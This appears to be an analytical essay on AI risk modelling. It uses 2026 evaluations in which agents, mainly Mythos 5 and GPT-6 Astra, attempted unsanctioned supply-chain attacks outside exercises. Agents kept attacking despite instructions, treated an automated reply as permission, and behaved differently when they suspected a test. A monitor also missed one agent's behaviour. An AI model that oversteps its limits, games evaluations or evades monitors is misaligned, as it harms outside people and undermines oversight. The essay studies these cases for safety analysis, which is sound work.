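In July 2026 AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately left internet access on and disabled the models' cyber classifiers, the filters that developers use to block hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations unconnected to the exercise. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into software that other people use, which is known as a supply-chain attack. A maintainer of the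 software rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The rest of the affected runs were Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
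| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5–14% |

Counting runs makes more sense than counting actions, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. The intervals are still probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the runs were independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. The 8% therefore combines runs in which the task was hard with runs in which it seemed impossible.

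The zero for the other five models is weak evidence that they are safe. They had about nine runs each, and a model with nine clean runs could still have a true rate of up to about 30%.

### A larger test in simulation

AISI then tested for the same behaviour in a simulation that could not affect anyone outside. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios in which a model faces a difficult hacking exercise, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to be on by accident. A second AI model simulates the outside world by writing the response to each command the tested model runs. The team ran each scenario five times, with the cyber classifiers off, and counted an attack as complete if the model tried to deliver malicious code to a software project outside the exercise.

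Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unrequested supply chain attack in 6.3% of runs, and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%. The older GPT-5.5 never did, but it faced a smaller set of scenarios.

Five runs of each of 100 scenarios would give 500 runs per model. If the runs were all independent, the intervals would be about 25–33% for Astra and 4.5–9% for Sol. But repeated runs of one scenario are likely to end similarly. If all five runs of each scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 100 independent results, and the intervals would widen to 21–39% for Astra and 3–13% for Sol. Astra's rate is 4.6 times Sol's, and the interval for that ratio is about 3 to 7 with independent runs and about 2 to 10 in the extreme case. The difference is therefore unlikely to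 be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

The choice of scenarios might also have exaggerated the difference, but only slightly. Ten of the 100 scenarios were the ones in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early tests, and it completed an attack in 26 of its 50 runs on them. If it had 500 runs altogether, leaving out those 50 would lower its rate only to about 27%.

Souly and colleagues also re-ran those ten scenarios to test a safeguard, adding one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The share of runs in which Astra completed an attack fell from 52% to 8% (4 of 49). Because the model and scenarios were the same, an analyst could enter the two figures in an event tree as the effect of clear instructions. The sixfold fall is larger than the 4.6-fold difference between the two models. But it comes from only ten scenarios, which AISI chose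 for their high attack rates, so the added sentence may prevent fewer attacks elsewhere.

### What the 4.6-fold difference measures

The figure of 4.6 may not be the factor by which a more capable model raises an anomaly's score. Astra is more capable than Sol at hacking. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs of AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, while Sol never succeeded. Greater skill probably also accounts for some of the difference in unrequested attacks, since many runs ended with the model still stuck on an early practical step.

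But the two models were also trained differently. OpenAI made changes ranging from the data Astra first learned from to the grading of its later training, and describes it as better aligned than Sol, meaning that its behaviour more closely matches what people intend. Two of OpenAI's own tests produced the opposite result from AISI's. One was based on the Hugging Face breach and gave the models difficult or impossible tasks. OpenAI reported that, without the usual safeguards, Sol exceeded its limits in 48% of cases and Astra in none. The other simulated 54,218 of the company's internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol, but searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

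| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's 100 scenarios | Completed an unrequested attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's test based on Hugging Face | Exceeded its limits | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | Flag for more serious misbehaviour | 0.13% | 0.06% |

The first two tests gave contrasting results, even though both put models under pressure with tasks they could not easily complete. One possible explanation is that OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face breach when it was preparing Astra, and the model may have learned to behave well in situations that resembled the breach but not in AISI's scenarios. The published results don't show whether this is right. Either way, a company that scores an anomaly needs a test that closely resembles it, because the same change of model can make one kind of misbehaviour more common and another less common.

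Even a closely matched test differs from ordinary use. For the test, AISI turned off OpenAI's standard safeguards, which are designed to block this kind of attack. An analyst can account for them by adding a separate branch. If a classifier missed one attack in 20, for example, Astra's 0.292 would fall to about 0.015.

The tests also had no person to answer the model's questions. In the ten selected scenarios, Astra requested permission for specific actions in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated reply, which told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. Sol never requested permission. A real supervisor might have stopped many of Astra's attacks by saying no, so the comparison may overstate how much more dangerous Astra would be than Sol in a company where someone reads such requests.

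### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently if it notices that its environment is artificial. It may carry out an attack because it thinks no real person will be harmed, which makes the measured rate too high, or hold back because it thinks testers are checking its conduct, which makes the rate too low.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked for both effects when they ran eight models through the 100 scenarios. In 89% of Astra's runs, its written reasoning included the claim that the responses to its commands were fabricated. The figure was 24% for Sol and below 10% for every other model.

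Astra completed an attack in 32% of runs this time and said the responses were fabricated in 89%. Those figures add up to 121%, so at least 21% of runs must have included both. At least 65% of Astra's attacks therefore came in runs where it had called its surroundings fake at some point. In the other 11% of runs, the attack rate could be anything from zero to 100%, so the totals are almost no help in estimating what Astra would do if it had no such suspicion.

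Souly and colleagues still consider the behaviour worrying. An attack outside the exercise breaks the instructions whether or not the target is real, and Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier called probably real. Its reasons for doubting that its surroundings were real weren't always sound. In one run it decided that a 64-character code was fake because it had miscounted the characters as 63. The claim that everything is simulated may sometimes be an excuse for the attack rather than its cause.

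The opposite effect makes it hard to interpret the low attack rates of some newer models. Mythos 5 attacked the most, and it raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models raised that possibility much more often and hardly ever attacked. They may have become safer, or better at recognising this kind of test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell which.

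Mythos 5's results also suggest that simulated rates can be far from real ones. It completed an attack in 60% of the simulated runs, but in July, with real internet access, it took an unsanctioned action of any kind in only 21% of runs. The scenarios imitated situations in which models had misbehaved before, so they were bound to produce high rates. They are better suited to comparing models or safeguards than to predicting how often an agent will attack someone in normal use.

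### Does a tendency survive in a stronger model?

An escalation score for a more capable model is based on the assumption that the tendency behind an anomaly will persist. Evidence on whether such tendencies persist from one model generation to the next is mixed.

| Model | Completed an attack | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
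| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

The rate rose with each of the three OpenAI models. Among Anthropic's models, it rose from 8% with Opus 4.8 to 60% with Mythos 5, then fell to 1% or less. Anyone who had extended the trend after Mythos 5 would have greatly overestimated the rate for Opus 5.

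Models' stated reasons for stopping may help an analyst decide which anomalies to take more seriously. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, but it mostly gave up because of practical obstacles, which a more capable model can often overcome, and its successors did complete attacks. When estimating what a more capable model would do, an analyst should therefore probably give a higher score to an attempt abandoned because the model couldn't work out the next step than to one abandoned as forbidden. This is only a rule of thumb, since the stated reasons may not be the real ones, and Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 also gave practical obstacles as their main reason before the rate fell.

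A low rate can also hide a tendency that appears later in a task. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July attack from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. Agents on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far, so the team could edit this summary and let the agent continue in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The more of this information the summary contained, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every one of these samples. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with an interval of 4–30%).

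The team then gave the same unfinished attack to other models. GPT-5.5, Sol, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 all frequently continued it. Only Opus 5.5 never did, perhaps partly because it more often suspected a test. The team left Astra out because it was too suspicious of its surroundings for its results to be informative.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 had almost never completed an attack in the 100 scenarios, but those scenarios start before the model has planned one, so they measure how often a model will begin an attack and carry it through. The replay measures how often a model continues an attack already under way, which is closer to the nuclear question of what happens after an initiating event. An escalation score for the July event should therefore use the replay rate, and an estimate of how often such events will happen should use the scenario rate. However, the other models took over a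 plan that Mythos 5 had made, so the replay doesn't show that they would have reached that point themselves.

Ordinary incidents provide weaker evidence of persistence. In 2025 Replit's coding agent ignored a written code freeze, and in 2026 the PocketOS agent, running a newer model, broke written rules against destructive commands. The products came from different companies, so the similarity may be a coincidence. AISI also has more direct evidence that breaking the rules of an exercise is common. On 21 July 2026, a week before it discovered the attack by Mythos 5, AISI reported in a blog post that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

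Because the results vary so much, a single multiplier for greater capability would be falsely precise. An analyst can instead give a range that includes the possibility that the tendency disappears, then run the same scenario on each new model.

### Risk models that experts build

Re-run tests cannot supply every probability, because nobody will stage a disaster to measure its frequency, and testing an AI model doesn't show whether a bank would notice a fraudulent payment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which came out of a workshop with 22 experts, covers three methods for estimating the missing probabilities.

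Anna Katariina Wisakanto and co-authors adapted probabilistic risk assessment, which includes event trees and the nuclear plant models, to AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* explains that assessors start from a structured list of an AI system's features, grouped into capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (what its surroundings let it do) and the areas of life it could affect. They trace how each feature could lead to harm, then work backwards from each harm to the features that would make it possible. They give each pathway a band of risk and write down their assumptions. The numbers come from the assessors' judgement, guided by standard scales, rather than from records of past failures.

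An anomaly such as the refused payment order could be evidence for moving a pathway into a higher band. But the bands describe a whole system, so two anomalies on the same pathway would probably get the same rating even if one came much closer to causing harm.

The non-profit SaferAI builds a separate model for each harmful scenario, such as criminals using AI to attack a company. It splits the attack into steps, and experts estimate how much AI raises the chance of success at each step, partly from AI models' scores on standard tests. A simulation then combines the estimates and their uncertainty. The steps resemble the branches of an event tree, but most of the scenarios start with a person who intends harm, so a payment order that an agent submits by mistake has no obvious place in them. To include it, an analyst would need a new scenario that starts with the agent's mistake.

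Krystal Jackson and co-authors use Bayesian networks to decide when a risk has become unacceptable. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, each with a table of probabilities that depend on the variables feeding into it. New evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others. This evidence can come from tests or observed incidents, so an anomaly fits more clearly into this method than into the other two.

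An invented example with the invoice agent shows how it works. Experts think there is a 10% chance that the agent is persistent, meaning that it tends to look for ways round a refusal. A persistent agent would do so after 30% of refusals and any other agent after 1%. Before the company has seen anything, the chance that the agent looks for a way round its next refusal is

0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.039.

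One night the agent looks for a way round a refusal. The chance that it is persistent rises to 0.03 / 0.039, or 77%, and the chance that it will do the same after the next refusal rises from 3.9% to 23%. These new estimates affect every task in which the agent might meet a refusal, and an event tree for that one night would not include that effect. But they depend heavily on the experts' starting estimate. If the experts had put the chance of persistence at 1% instead of 10%, the chance of a repeat would be 7.7%.

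Larger networks need many more such numbers. A yes-or-no variable that depends on four others needs 16 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Experts find it hard to give even a few well-calibrated estimates, meaning ones that match how often things happen.

### Why nobody has validated these models

Engineers can check a model of a diesel generator against decades of starts and failures. AI risk models have no equivalent record because the severe outcomes they are meant to forecast have not occurred. A year without a catastrophe gives almost no evidence for choosing between a model that puts the annual chance of one at 1 in 1,000 and a model that puts it at 1 in 10,000, since under both, such a year is very likely.

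Near misses could provide more data, but companies rarely publish them, and a count is of little use without the number of runs that could have gone wrong. Anthropic searched its transcripts for more cases like those in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged and found the four known incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity. All four happened in tests by one partner, where a mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Dividing four by 9.2 million therefore gives a misleading rate of about one in 2.3 million. The useful denominator is the number of runs with that mistake, which may be far smaller.

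The steps in an AI accident also tend to depend on one another. For the persistent agent, multiplying 0.039 by itself gives a 0.15% chance that it looks for a way round both of its first two refusals. The correct figure is 0.9%, six times higher, because the same tendency is behind both attempts. A Bayesian network can include such links, but only if someone has thought of them, and some are easy to miss. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. The same faulty reasoning can therefore encourage an attack and hide it from the monitor.

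AI systems also change faster than anyone can update the models of their risks. A risk model based on Sol's failures in Zero Energy would have given a well-protected network a good chance of withstanding an attack. Both Astra models then broke through in every completed run. The simulated network had no security staff, and a setup error gave the models a head start, so real companies may be safer than this suggests. Still, Help Net Security reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

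Researchers have proposed partial substitutes for validation, which can't show that a probability is correct but make it easier to find out when one is wrong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, published in September 2026, recommends combining risk models with independent evaluations, publishing the models at different levels of detail for different readers, and creating institutions that keep them up to date. It also lists tracking assumptions among the open questions. Such tracking would have helped with Zero Energy, because anyone who had recorded the assumption that AI cannot break into a well-protected network would have known which estimates to revise.

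The same month, AISI called information from earlier incidents a valuable tool for assessing models but said that finding new kinds of failure remained an open problem, Help Net Security reported. The Good–Turing formula can at least estimate how often new kinds will appear. It divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 1,000 runs produce 12 types of failure and four of them occur only once, the chance that the next run produces a new type is about 0.4%.

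A developer who checks this figure after every run and stops testing as soon as it looks low will often stop too early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it, and tests it on records of real coding agents. The limit covers how often an unseen failure will occur but not how much damage it will do. It also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use or that the developer can correct for the difference. Developers need to redo the count for each new model.

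The probabilities of the more common branches of an event tree are easier to check. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 includes forecasts of misaligned behaviour from simulations of ChatGPT and internal traffic. A company can compare such forecasts with what its monitors find after release. If agents misbehave in 0.1% of simulated tasks and 1% of real ones, the company knows its simulation is too optimistic, but it still can't check the probability of a disaster.

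### Accidents that aren't chains of failures

A more basic objection comes from systems safety, a field that studies how people, machines and organisations together produce accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that accidents arise from combinations of conditions rather than chains of separate failures. An accident can happen even when every component does what its designers intended.

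They give the example of an American healthcare model that identified patients in need of extra care. Its developers used past spending as a measure of how ill people were. Because of wider inequalities, Black patients had spent less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. No safeguard had broken, so an analyst would have had no safeguard failure to put on an event tree.

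Kroll and colleagues also criticise the habit of multiplying small failure probabilities and then ignoring the result because it is tiny. The probabilities often come from a component's manufacturer and assume proper maintenance, so the result can be far too low in a badly run organisation.

AISI's July incident fits this criticism fairly well. The sandbox held, but AISI had deliberately left off the classifiers and the limits on internet access. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier models, and it says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. An event tree can give each missing safeguard a failure probability of 1, but it has no branch for the outdated decision that left so many of them off at once.

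Defenders of a score can reply that a ranking needs much less accuracy than a forecast. Suppose the true scores of a company's anomalies typically differ from the middle of the range by a factor of ten, the analyst's errors are just as large, and both follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. In a randomly chosen pair of anomalies, the riskier one still gets the higher score three times out of four. But the sum of all the scores will on average be about 14 times too high, because a tenfold overestimate adds much more to the sum than a tenfold underestimate takes away. The company can therefore use the scores to decide which anomalies to investigate first, but not to estimate its total risk.

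The reply works only if the errors affect different events about equally. If overwork makes reviewers three times as likely to miss a dangerous action, events with one human review become three times as risky, while the risk of events that depend only on automatic limits stays the same. A ranking that ignores the overwork will put some of the wrong events at the top. Events in which nothing failed are a bigger problem, since they may never enter the ranking. A company can reduce this risk by investigating a random sample of low-scoring and unscored events alongside the highest-scoring ones, and by asking in each case why its safeguards were set up as they were.
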